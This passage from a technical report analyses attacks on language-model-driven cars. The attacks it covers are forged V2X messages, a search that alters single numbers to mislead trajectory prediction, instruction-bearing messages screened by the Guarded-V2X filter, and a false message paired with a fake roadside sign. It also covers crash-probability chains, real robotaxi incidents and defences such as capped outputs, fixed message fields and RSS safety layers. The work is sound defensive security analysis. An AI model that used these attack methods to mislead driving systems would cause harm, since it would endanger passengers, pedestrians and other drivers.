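How well the agents identified the attacker also depended on the attack. Their F1 score was 33% for delayed and replayed messages, 51% for dropped messages, 62% for false content and 67% when the attacker added forged identities. An F1 of 67% could mean that a third of the cars the agents accuse are honest and that they miss a third of the attackers. For replayed messages, the agents first flagged the attacker after about two steps on average, so the low F1 must come from missing the attacker later or accusing honest cars.

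A language model is an odd choice for detecting replayed messages, since the timestamp check on a signed V2X link would catch most of them.

Gao and colleagues didn't report a run with the defence on and no attack. Such a run would show how many honest messages the agents throw away, and how much of the radio's benefit they lose by doing so.

### The time it takes to check

The simulator didn't move the cars until every model had finished, so slow checks had no effect on the driving. On a road, the car would keep moving during the check. The next table shows how well different models identified attackers who used false content and forged identities, and how long the three agents took. The last column applies these times to the example car, assuming it gets a true warning of a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead and holds 50 km/h until the check is complete.

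| Model used for checking | F1 | Response time | Braking then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 0.98 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.5% | 0.73 s | 1.9 m/s² |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.9% | 1.01 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.4% | 2.81 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.5% | 3.10 s | 5.7 m/s² |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 0.74 s | 1.9 m/s² |

With no delay, the car would need to brake gently, at 1.6 metres per second squared. A check of about one second is tolerable here, but a three-second check would require something close to an emergency stop. Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds, which none of the models met.

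The car doesn't have to wait for the result, however, if it brakes gently while the agents are still checking.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. Even in this group, the best detector was also one of the fastest. GPT-4.1-mini, the model that drove the cars, was a very poor detector, so a carmaker shouldn't assume that the driving model can check the messages it receives.

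### Why more forged cars didn't make the attack worse

In SafeCoop, forged identities seemed to weaken the attack, even though they should make a lie more convincing. The driving score was 30.31 with false content alone, 35.13 with three forged cars, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with twenty.

Gao and colleagues think the extra text gave the model more computation before it answered. To test this, they replaced the other cars' messages with meaningless characters. The score rose from 34.72 with no characters to 35.24 with 1,024 and 40.02 with 4,096. Other research has found that filler text can improve a language model's answers, so the explanation is plausible.

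Chance is also a plausible explanation, because differences of about five points are small for this kind of test, as the unstable scores in *ICR-Drive* showed. The simulator also didn't count the extra computing time, whereas a longer prompt could delay a real car's response. An operator shouldn't conclude that forged identities are harmless, or that padding the prompt makes driving safer.

Real messages raised the score by 21 points over having no radio, and meaningless characters raised it by 5, so part of the benefit of language messages may not come from their content. A tester can check this by including a run with neutral text of the same length.

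### One falsified number

Numeric messages can also mislead a language model. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked a version of Llama-2-13B trained to predict how a vehicle will move over the next four seconds and whether it will change lanes. The model's prompt lists the vehicle's motion and the speeds and distances of its neighbours. The data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

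The attacker changes one number about one neighbouring vehicle by at most 10%. A search program tries different changes, observes the model's predictions and keeps the changes that cause the largest errors. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. These are the results on 1,000 samples:

| Condition | Position error after 4 s | Lane-change F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 m | 92% |
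| Random change of the same size | 0.66 m | 91% |
| Change chosen by the search | 0.90 m | 81% |

The position error grew by 29%, although the paper's text gives 19% in one place. The effect on lane-change predictions is more worrying. Without the attack, the model recognised every vehicle that was going to stay in its lane. With the attack, it recognised only 76% of them, and only 38% when the attacker could change the number by up to 30%. A car that wrongly predicts that a neighbouring vehicle will cut in might brake for no reason.

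Random changes to the messages had almost no effect, so a tester who only adds noise would miss the weakness. The tester has to search for harmful values, as in tests with signs and patches.

The larger model was more accurate than a 7-billion-parameter version before the attack, but almost no better under it. The smaller version's F1 fell from 87% to 80%, while the larger model's fell to 81%. A version of the larger model that wrote out the notable features of the scene before answering did better, with its F1 falling from 95% to 88%. Wang and Liu see this as a promising defence, but writing out the features takes more computing time.

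The attack would be harder to carry out in traffic than in this test. The search scored each change by comparing the model's prediction with the path the vehicle actually took, which an attacker on the road can't know in advance. It also queried the model many times for each scene, and real traffic would keep moving during those queries. The study measured predictions on recorded data, and no car acted on them, so it provides no evidence about crashes.

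Simple checks could also catch some of the altered values. If a neighbouring vehicle driving at 90 km/h reports a speed that is 10% too high, then after two seconds its reported position will be 5 metres behind where that speed would have put it. The receiver can notice the mismatch unless the attacker falsifies the positions to match. A radar measurement of the vehicle would reveal the false speed in either case, as long as the radar has a clear view.

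### A filter for messages that contain instructions

Guarded-V2X, the system whose filter supplied the detection figure in the risk calculation, deals with text that tries to manipulate the model. In the design by Dewangan and Msahli, a message passes through several stages:

1. A rule-based filter searches for known manipulative phrases and disguised characters.
2. A small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be hostile.
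3. A language model processes the message. It may consult only signed documents, and must give its decision in a fixed format that software can check.
4. A group of judges votes on the proposed action. The judges see the type of action, its risk score and the tool it would use, but never the original text.
5. A separate limit controls how often the model can use its tools.

Hiding the message text from the judges is a good idea because an instruction in a message can't influence a judge that never reads it. The fixed format also helps because the model can't trigger an action that the format doesn't allow.

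The paper's main result is that Guarded-V2X produced no unsafe output in 500 trials in which the attacker used a harmless-looking first message to prepare the model for a hostile second one. But according to one passage of the paper, six models without any protection each failed only three times in the same 500 trials, a rate of 0.6%. Zero failures in 500 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence, so the test is too small to show that the system made a difference.

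It is also odd that models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4.5-Turbo failed exactly three times each. These counts conflict with figures elsewhere in the paper, which imply that GPT-4.5-Turbo failed in about 34% of these trials and put two smaller models above 40%.

Guarded-V2X did less well against hostile instructions in a single message, accepting 55 to 58% of them, while unprotected models accepted all of them. Dewangan and Msahli explain that they ran this test before adjusting the classifier's threshold and adding the judges, and they report rates below 5% for the finished system. The threshold can't explain much of that improvement, because in their own measurements the classifier missed only 6.9% of hostile inputs even at a less strict setting than in the early test.

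Most of the data was synthetic. In a test on 500 real roadside notices, some of which the team had altered to make them hostile, the classifier missed 4.2% of the hostile ones, twice its miss rate on the synthetic data. It also blocked 3.1% of the harmless ones.

The protective stages alone took up to 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, within the design limit of 150 milliseconds. In the tests with large models on a central server, however, a complete answer took up to 4.1 seconds in 95% of cases. The example car covers 1.6 metres in 118 milliseconds but 57 metres in 4.1 seconds, so it would have almost reached the stopped vehicle before the answer arrived.

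Dewangan and Msahli don't intend the system for collision avoidance. An operator could use it to screen roadworks notices before they reach the example car's prompt, but its test results don't support using it to decide whether the car should brake.

### Testing the example car

The tester can now return to the warning of a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead and run the same simulated approach with different messages:

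| Message in the prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | Normal driving on the same road |
| Neutral text of the same length | The effect of a longer prompt |
| True warning, as numbers | Whether the car uses good information |
| True warning, as a sentence | The effect of the wording |
| False warning | The effect of a lie |
| False warning with an instruction | Whether the model obeys other cars |
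| False report that the road is clear | Whether a message can override the car's sensors |

The simulator's clock has to keep running while the models compute. The tester should repeat each version and record how hard the car brakes, whether it leaves its lane and whether it finishes the route. The tester also needs to report the number of collisions and the distance driven.

While the bend blocks the view, the car should brake gently, at about 1.6 metres per second squared, whether the warning is true or false. It fails the test if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared or ignores the warning. Adding an instruction to the message should not change the car's response.

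The false all-clear message needs a stricter rule. If the cameras show a pedestrian on the crossing, no message from another vehicle should make the car drive on, however many senders repeat it.

The tester should then let the car round the bend, where its sensors can detect that the road is empty. The warning should disappear from the prompt, or at least stop affecting the path, within a second or two. If the car keeps driving slowly because the old warning is still in its prompt, an attacker can hold it at that speed with one message instead of a steady stream.

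## Tracing a wrong output to a crash

Most of the tests described so far end when the model gives a wrong output. For anyone to get hurt, that output has to change how the car moves, and the car has to hit something or make someone else crash. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines an attack on the whole system as successful only if the wrong prediction affects later components and makes the system fail.

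### Five steps to a collision

An attack on the example car's model causes a crash only if five things happen:

1. **The input reaches the model.** The camera captures a readable image of the sign, or the radio message gets into the prompt.
2. **The output is wrong.** The model proposes a dangerous path.
3. **The error lasts long enough.** Wrong paths continue until the car can no longer recover by itself.
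4. **No other layer stops it.** The emergency brake, for example, doesn't act or acts too late.
5. **Nobody else avoids the collision.** The pedestrian doesn't jump back, or the driver behind doesn't brake in time.

The probability that one attempt causes a crash is

P(crash) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

where the bar means "given that". P(3 | 1, 2), for example, is the probability that the error lasts long enough, given that the input arrived and the output was wrong.

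An attack success rate usually estimates only P(2 | 1), because the tester makes sure that the input reaches the model and doesn't test what happens after the output. Suppose a hostile sign is readable on half of the taxi's passes and misleads the model on 80% of those. The error lasts long enough in 10% of those cases, the emergency brake fails to prevent the collision in 5% of those, and the pedestrian fails to get away in half of the remaining cases. The probability of a crash is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 passes. If the other probabilities are the same, a second sign that misleads the model only 40% of the time, but whose errors last long enough in 40% of cases, is twice as likely to cause a crash.

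In their survey of vision-language-action models, Li and colleagues treat attack success and collisions as separate measures. They describe how long an attack's effects last as "critical but often overlooked".

### How a 71% success rate caused no violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) most clearly measured the gap between the second step and the rest, using conventional object detectors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, they tested published patterns that make detectors miss stop signs. They printed full-size signs, filmed them on the road from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then removed detections at the same rates in a simulator, where a complete driving system tracked objects, planned and braked.

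The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at any tested speed from 25 to 35 mph.

The patterns worked best at long range, where the detectors often missed ordinary signs too. At closer range, the detectors found the sign often enough for the tracking software to register it while the car could still stop. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the detector found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The tracking software also kept the sign registered when the detector briefly missed it.

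Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car can stop. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks.

| Detector | Speed | Attack success rate: original | Attack success rate: redesigned | Stop-sign violations: original | Stop-sign violations: redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
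| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 100% |

For YOLO v2, the success rate rose by 17 percentage points, while violations rose from 0% to 100% of runs. For YOLO v3, a success rate of 70.4% led to violations in 40% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 30 mph. Under two of the tracker settings, violations from one original attack fell from 20% and 50% of runs to none when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared instead of 3.4.

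A tester therefore can't convert an attack success rate into a crash rate with a fixed factor. The zero for stop signs also doesn't apply to other objects. A published pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs before the redesign and 82% after it.

Each violation rate in the table comes from only ten runs, and the two pedestrian figures are averages over nine sets of ten runs. The driving system had no language model and no separate emergency brake. A model that plans directly from images may have no tracker to retain a sign it stops detecting, so the example car could do worse than the simulated one.

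### When one cause affects several steps

Multiplying the average rates for the five steps works only if the steps are independent, and in traffic they often aren't. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the cameras and the radar. Rain can blur the camera image, lengthen the stopping distance and make it harder for other drivers to react.

In the invented example, the error lasted long enough in 10% of cases and the emergency brake failed in 5%. If these failures are unrelated, both happen in 0.5% of cases. But suppose a parked van causes all of the brake's failures, and the model's error always lasts long enough when the van is there. Both then happen in 5% of cases, and the probability of a crash rises from one in 1,000 passes to one in 100. Testing the model and the brake separately would give the same 10% and 5% in either situation.

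An attacker can make this worse by choosing where to put the sign. If the radar has a poor view of one crossing, the brake is less effective against a sign there than the citywide average suggests. The tester therefore has to run the model, the brake and the rest of the car together in the same scenes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the stop-sign results and calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

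### Case one: the car fails to brake

The example car is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into its path 30 metres ahead. Assume that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared when the model plans an emergency stop, slightly less than the separate emergency brake can achieve. The distance it needs after braking begins is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres

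Every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres. The delay includes the time during which the model's output is wrong, the computing time of the first correct plan and the time the brakes take to respond. If the car can't stop within the distance d, its speed on impact is

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − v × delay))

as long as braking begins before the car reaches the pedestrian. The last column of the table is an estimate explained below.

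| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Result | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | Stops 9.3 m short | None |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Stops 2.3 m short | None |
| 1.2 s | 16.7 m | Hits at 9 km/h | Under 1% |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | Hits at 29 km/h | About 5% |
| 2.0 s | 27.8 m | Hits at 46 km/h | About 20% |
| No braking | 30 m | Hits at 50 km/h | About 30% |

The longest delay that still avoids a collision is about 1.17 seconds, or some 11 planning cycles. Beyond that, the impact speed rises quickly, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. An extra 0.3 seconds turns a collision at 9 km/h into one at 29 km/h.

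On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a half-second delay leads to a collision at about 10 km/h. The same half-second error is harmless on a dry road, so the tester should report how long an error lasted and what the road conditions were.

All this assumes that the fourth step fails. If the radar detects the pedestrian and the emergency brake engages at least 12 metres from them, the taxi stops in time whatever the model plans. If the brake engages only 8 metres away, perhaps because a van hid the pedestrian, the taxi hits them at 29 km/h.

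### How impact speed relates to the risk of death

Published estimates of a pedestrian's risk of dying in a collision differ. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of streets in Toronto, cites two sets of figures. One puts the risk at 10% at 30 km/h and more than 80% at 50 km/h. The other, from a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies), puts it at 5% at 30 km/h.

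That meta-analysis, by Hussain and colleagues in 2019, also found that each additional km/h raises the odds of death by about 11%. The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, so a risk of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053. The resulting curve is

odds of death = 0.053 × 1.11^(impact speed in km/h − 30)

At 50 km/h, this gives odds of 0.43 and a risk of 30%, far below the 80% or more implied by the other figures. Real crash data fit the lower estimate better. *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre* (Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues, 2010) reports on 37 pedestrians in collisions at an average speed of 49.5 km/h, of whom 24% died. The sample is small and its speeds ranged from 28 to 93 km/h, so it can't confirm the exact curve, but it makes a death rate above 80% at 50 km/h look implausible.

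The curve covers only deaths. A pedestrian who survives a collision at 29 km/h may still have a serious head injury. The pedestrian's age and the shape of the car's front also affect the outcome. The assessor can use the curve to compare two delays, but shouldn't treat a 5% risk of death as a mild result.

### Case two: the car brakes for nothing

Li and colleagues also list phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, among the hazards of driving models. The danger here is being hit from behind. Suppose a false message makes the example car brake at 7 metres per second squared while a human driver is following at the same speed, one second (13.9 metres) behind. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard.

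The following car repeats the taxi's change of speed 1.5 seconds later, so the gap shrinks by

reaction time × speed lost by the taxi

If the taxi brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 1.5 × 13.9 = 20.8 metres. Only 13.9 metres are available, so the car behind hits the stationary taxi at about 35 km/h.

If the taxi corrects its error after one second, it has slowed by only 7 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 10.5 metres and the cars don't touch. With these assumptions, the taxi can brake hard for about 1.3 seconds before a collision becomes unavoidable. If it instead brakes gently, at the 1.6 metres per second squared suggested for an unconfirmed warning, the gap shrinks by only 1.8 metres before the driver behind reacts.

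The taxi's emergency brake can't prevent a car behind from hitting it after a false stop. The outcome depends on the following driver, whom the taxi's maker can't control. Looking at a phone, following too closely or driving on worn tyres could each be enough to cause a crash.

### Case three: a false message and a misleading scene agree

A car that receives a doubtful radio message can check it against its camera images. This check is less reliable if the attacker who sent the message also controls part of the scene.

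Suppose the example car receives a digitally signed but false message that its lane is closed beyond a bend, and a false sign by the road appears to direct traffic into the oncoming lane. The message alone would justify only gentle slowing, because no other evidence would support it. The sign alone would conflict with the map and the absence of any roadworks notice. Together they look like ordinary roadworks, which often come with both a notice and a sign.

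Suppose, as an invented example, that the odds of a real closure at this place are one to 1,000. A closure message is 100 times as likely to arrive if the closure is real, and the car is 50 times as likely to encounter such a sign. If the car treats them as independent evidence, the odds become

1/1,000 × 100 × 50 = 5

so the car estimates the probability of a closure at 83%. But if anyone who fakes the message will also fake the sign, the sign adds no evidence. The odds are then only 1/1,000 × 100 = 0.1, a probability of 9%.

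The attack affects several of the five steps at once. The model proposes a path into the wrong lane. The error persists after the taxi has passed the sign, because the message stays in the prompt. The cross-check between camera and radio fails too, and the emergency brake doesn't react to an empty lane.

Now an oncoming car appears round the bend, 40 metres away and also driving at 50 km/h. Even if the taxi's emergency brake acts at once, the oncoming driver has only 28 metres in which to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, that driver needs 34.6 metres and hits the taxi at about 35 km/h. Stopping was enough to protect the pedestrian in case one, but here it leaves the taxi in the path of another vehicle.

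None of the studies covered here tested a false V2X message together with a misleading scene. The closest tests either combined forged identities with false messages, both over the radio, or combined image triggers with language triggers in a poisoned model. Teymoorianfard and colleagues attacked Alpamayo through its text prompt and left combined image and text attacks to future work.

The combination is probably harder for the attacker. Li and colleagues argue that an attack becomes harder to hide when the attacker has to manipulate more inputs in a consistent way. Here, the attacker needs both an enrolled radio device and access to the roadside, and the two have to match in time and place. The argument holds only if the car checks those inputs against each other. But the example car puts radio text and camera images into one model, which may treat their agreement as confirmation.

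A tester can measure the combined effect by running the scene with no false inputs, with only the false message, with only the false sign, and with both. If the taxi enters the wrong lane in 2% of runs with either one alone and 40% with both, testing the channels separately would have missed nearly all of the danger. A fifth version with real roadworks shows whether the taxi can still follow a legitimate diversion.

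### What a human driver changes

In a supervised Level 2 car, the driver can interrupt the chain at the fourth step if the error becomes visible early enough for them to act.

In case one, the driver might need 1.5 seconds to notice that the car isn't braking and press the pedal. With the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, that is a third of a second too long, and the car hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. If the driver can recognise the problem at 50 metres, they have 2.6 seconds to react and the car stops in time.

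Needless braking leaves the driver less room to correct the error. By the time the driver overrides the brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car has lost 38 km/h, and a vehicle following one second behind will hit it. Steering errors can also develop too quickly for the driver to correct. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work in which Sato and colleagues used patterns on the road surface to make a car with automated lane centring leave its lane within the driver's reaction time.

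The driver's response isn't independent of the earlier steps either. Darkness and glare affect people as well as cameras, and a false diversion sign could mislead both. A driver who has watched the system work correctly for months may also be slower to suspect a fault. So an assessor can't assume that every customer will react as quickly as an alert test driver who expects an attack.

A remote helper is a poor substitute for a driver in all three cases. The helper may be able to free a stopped taxi, but a collision that develops in one or two seconds leaves no time to send images and wait for an answer.

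### One model in many cars

Cars that run the same model can all make the same mistake whenever they receive the same input, while human drivers make different mistakes at different times. Li and colleagues warn of "correlated errors induced by a common model checkpoint", where the checkpoint is one saved version of a model that a whole fleet uses.

The average number of failures doesn't capture the risk of many cars failing at once. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. The operator can plan for about ten failures a day. If a shared trigger instead makes all 1,000 fail on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but on that day the cars may block roads across the city and overload the help desk.

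A single sign can also threaten many cars without stopping them all at once. At the earlier rate of one crash in 1,000 passes, a sign that cars pass 300 times a day has a 26% chance of causing at least one crash on a given day, if the passes are independent. When cars share a weakness, their crashes cluster where and when the sign works best.

Ordinary faults have already affected whole fleets. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). No attacker was involved, but the recall shows that thousands of cars can share one weakness in interpreting a road scene. Several carmakers may also share a weakness if they distil their models from the same teacher model.

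A shared model also has an advantage, because the operator can correct every car with one update, provided the update works. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether a Waymo software fix had worked, after reports that the company's robotaxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses. The investigation covered nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

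### What has happened on real roads

In the best-known remote attack on a car, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile-data connection in 2015. The attack didn't involve a driving model. A journalist who had agreed to the experiment was driving the Jeep on a motorway in St. Louis when the researchers cut power to its wheels in traffic. In a later test away from the motorway, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

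Miller and Valasek sent commands to the car's control systems, so they didn't need to make any software misread the road. Their attack showed that strangers can interfere with a moving car from far away, and that one flaw can exist in a very large number of vehicles. It provides no evidence about how often a hostile sign or message would mislead a language model.

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed what can happen when many driverless cars stop together. Traffic lights went out, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve round them, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune reports that a substation fire caused the outage.

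Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Smart Cities Dive reported that so many cars sent requests at once that the company couldn't keep up. Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, and it announced software improvements across its fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars could therefore handle most individual junctions, but they relied on a shared remote team that was overloaded.

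At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving calls about robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that over a hundred cars stalled, some of them on elevated roads. Passengers waited up to two hours, and the stationary cars led to several rear-end collisions, though nobody reported injuries, according to TechNode (2026). Carscoops describes dashcam footage of one collision with a robotaxi stopped in the centre lane. The driver said there had been no time to react.

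These crashes resemble case two, except that the following drivers came upon a car that had already stopped. Stopping can be unsafe even when every passenger in the stopped car is unhurt.

Early official accounts blamed a system malfunction. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, attributed the stoppage to lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that made the cars stop where they were. According to the article, a draft national standard would require automated cars to handle such a loss with their own onboard systems.

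That explanation is not an official finding. In September, Baidu still hadn't disclosed the specific cause, although service had resumed in parts of the city, according to the Chinese outlet FintecDaily (*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆*, 2026). Accounts of the emergency buttons conflict. TechNode reports that they failed, while a passenger quoted by FintecDaily reached customer service within seconds and was told that the network was at fault. China resumed its authorisation of robotaxis in July after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

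None of these reports attributes a crash to an attack on a driving language model, and no such case had become widely known by December 2026. The Wuhan record contains no evidence of an attack, but outsiders can't rule one out because no technical investigation has been published.

### What crash reports would miss

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because crash reports aren't designed to find this kind of attack. A report can record the place, speed, damage and injuries without including the text in the model's prompt. If that text came from a sign, the attacker may have removed the sign before investigators arrive. A false radio message leaves no trace unless the car stores the messages it receives.

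Crash records wouldn't link some harm to the attacked car. If a taxi brakes for nothing and the driver behind swerves into another vehicle, the taxi may drive away undamaged. If the taxi is hit from behind, the report may list the following driver as at fault for keeping too short a distance. In a Level 2 car, investigators may blame the supervising driver for not intervening. Near misses and brief stops may go unreported, although they could be the first sign that someone is testing an attack.

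To establish the cause, an investigator needs the camera images, the full prompt, the received messages, the model version, the proposed paths and the emergency brake's record from the seconds before the crash. They can then rerun the model with and without the suspicious input, such as a sign. If the model plans to drive on in 60 of 100 replays with the sign and in 2 of 100 with the sign edited out, the sign very probably caused the wrong output.

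Such a replay doesn't prove that anyone intended harm, since an innocent advertisement could have the same effect. It also covers only the second step. The investigator still has to calculate whether the car would have stopped without the error, and find out why the emergency brake and the other road users didn't prevent the collision.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Those miles provide much evidence about ordinary traffic, but they can't fill this gap because nobody has published how many of them, if any, included an attempt to mislead the model.

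## Choosing defences and checking what they cost

Nobody knows how often people try to mislead driving models, so an operator can't judge a defence only by the attacks it might stop. The defence runs on every trip, and on nearly all of them it can only add delay, lose information or cause needless braking.

Defences can usefully be ordered by how much they depend on recognising an attack. A cap on acceleration still works against a type of hostile sign nobody has seen before, but a filter for hostile signs has to recognise the sign.

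### Limiting what the model can output

The simplest defence restricts what the model can make the car do. The example car's model could choose from a short list of actions, such as keep lane, slow down, stop or pull away, and ordinary software would turn the choice into a path. Any other text from the model would not affect the driving.

A model limited to a short list of driving actions can still choose the wrong one. In the CHAI tests, GPT-4o chose from such a list and picked the attacker's action for more than 80% of the street photographs. The assessor should therefore work out what happens if the model picks the most harmful action at the worst moment, and limit the damage that action can do.

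The taxi that waited 3 metres before a crossing needed 1.7 seconds to reach it, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. If its acceleration is capped at 1 metre per second squared for the first few metres, it needs 2.4 seconds, so a hostile sign has to mislead the model in about 24 planning cycles in a row instead of 17. The cap delays the taxi by 0.7 seconds at every such stop, even when there is no attacker.

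Limits can also make driving worse. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to the research system LMDrive in the CARLA simulator. The monitor was meant to take over when the planned direction contradicted the route or the car got stuck. It never did so in 96 logged runs, but its software also capped steering and throttle the whole time. When LMDrive had detailed text about nearby hazards, the software cut LMDrive's driving score from 40.45 to 35.74.

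The team thinks this happened because the better-informed model steered harder to avoid hazards and the cap cut those manoeuvres short. That is plausible but unproven, because they didn't repeat the test without the cap and the margins of error overlap slightly. Without the detailed text, the same software made little difference. An operator should therefore retest the limits after every model update.

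### Keeping text from acting as an instruction

The example car's model receives text from radio messages, passengers and memory in one prompt. For a V2X warning, ordinary software could pass the model only a few fixed fields, such as the type of hazard, its distance and whether the car's own sensors confirm it. An instruction hidden in a free-text field would then never reach the model.

This defence stops commands, but it would still let through false data, such as a false distance. The same is true of the text normaliser in *ReasonBreak*, which repairs garbled words, and of the judges in Guarded-V2X, which never see the original message.

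Fixed fields also lose information, such as a roadworks notice's explanation of an unusual diversion. Their layout can affect driving too. LMDrive's driving score rose from 32.54 to 38.71 when Li and colleagues gave it extra facts about the scene in ordinary phrases, but fell to 8.43 when they presented the scene in another system's full layout of labelled fields, probably because LMDrive had never trained on such labels. Software can check the fields in any format, but the text that reaches the model should resemble its training text.

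Separating instructions from other text is much harder with a camera, because a sign and its surroundings arrive as one image. Software could mask all text that isn't on a recognised traffic sign, but it would have to recognise the genuine signs, and it would hide a handwritten road-closed notice along with a hostile poster.

### A safety layer that checks the path

An independent safety layer doesn't need to establish why a path is dangerous. The example car's emergency brake is a minimal version, which acts only when an object is already too close. A fuller version would check each path before the car drives it:

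1. The model proposes a path.
2. The layer makes its own list of objects, with positions and speeds, from sensor data that hasn't passed through the model.
3. It checks that the car can physically follow the path.
4. For each point on the path, it predicts where the objects will be and applies fixed rules, such as a minimum distance.
5. If every point passes, the motion controller receives the path. If not, the layer brakes or substitutes a path that it has already checked.

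A well-known distance rule comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. The minimum distance to a vehicle ahead is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v is the car's speed and v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead. ρ is the car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is its minimum braking afterwards. b_f is the maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the rule assumes the rear car accelerates as much as it can before reacting and then brakes only gently, while the front car brakes as hard as it can.

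Suppose the taxi and the vehicle ahead are both doing 50 km/h. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 7 for the taxi and 8 for the other vehicle, the minimum distance is

d = 4.2 + 0.1 + 15.0 − 12.1 = 7.2 metres

The vehicle is 12 metres ahead, so the current gap is safe. A hostile sign then makes the model plan to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After 0.9 seconds on this path, the gap would be 11.2 metres, but the taxi's higher speed would require 11.7 metres. The layer rejects the path before the taxi speeds up, and would do the same if a patch or a false message had caused the error.

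*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a formal proof that the rule prevents such collisions, within its model of how the cars move. The result is only as good as the values that go into the formula, and the required gap is sensitive to them:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 m |
| The taxi can count on braking at only 4 m/s² | 18.4 m |
| The vehicle ahead is stationary | 19.3 m |
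| The response time is 1 second | 20.9 m |

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that allowing for worst-case variation can make the limits on a car's driving much stricter, and that the rule still can't guarantee safety in some situations. In city traffic, other drivers would also keep moving into a 20-metre gap, and the taxi would have to slow down each time to restore it.

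### What strict rules do to ordinary driving

A badly chosen rule can make driving worse overall. Li and colleagues also tested a simple emergency brake on a version of LMDrive. The brake engaged whenever the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) fell below two seconds. The driving score dropped from 32.49 to 22.02, and the share of the route completed fell from 45% to 34%.

The car kept braking for things it wouldn't have hit, and the simulator ended some routes because the car was blocked. The penalty factor for collisions and violations worsened from 0.754 to 0.658, so the car made less progress without becoming safer. At 50 km/h, the two-second rule brakes for a stationary object 27.8 metres away, about 8 metres earlier than the RSS rule with the values above.

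*Drive the Thoughts* tested a different two-second rule, which raised an alarm if any road user was inside the area the car could reach in that time. On 100 recorded plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, it flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe plans and 33 of the 91 safe ones, so even a simple rule can raise many false alarms. The researchers describe it as a simple reference point, and a better rule could do much better.

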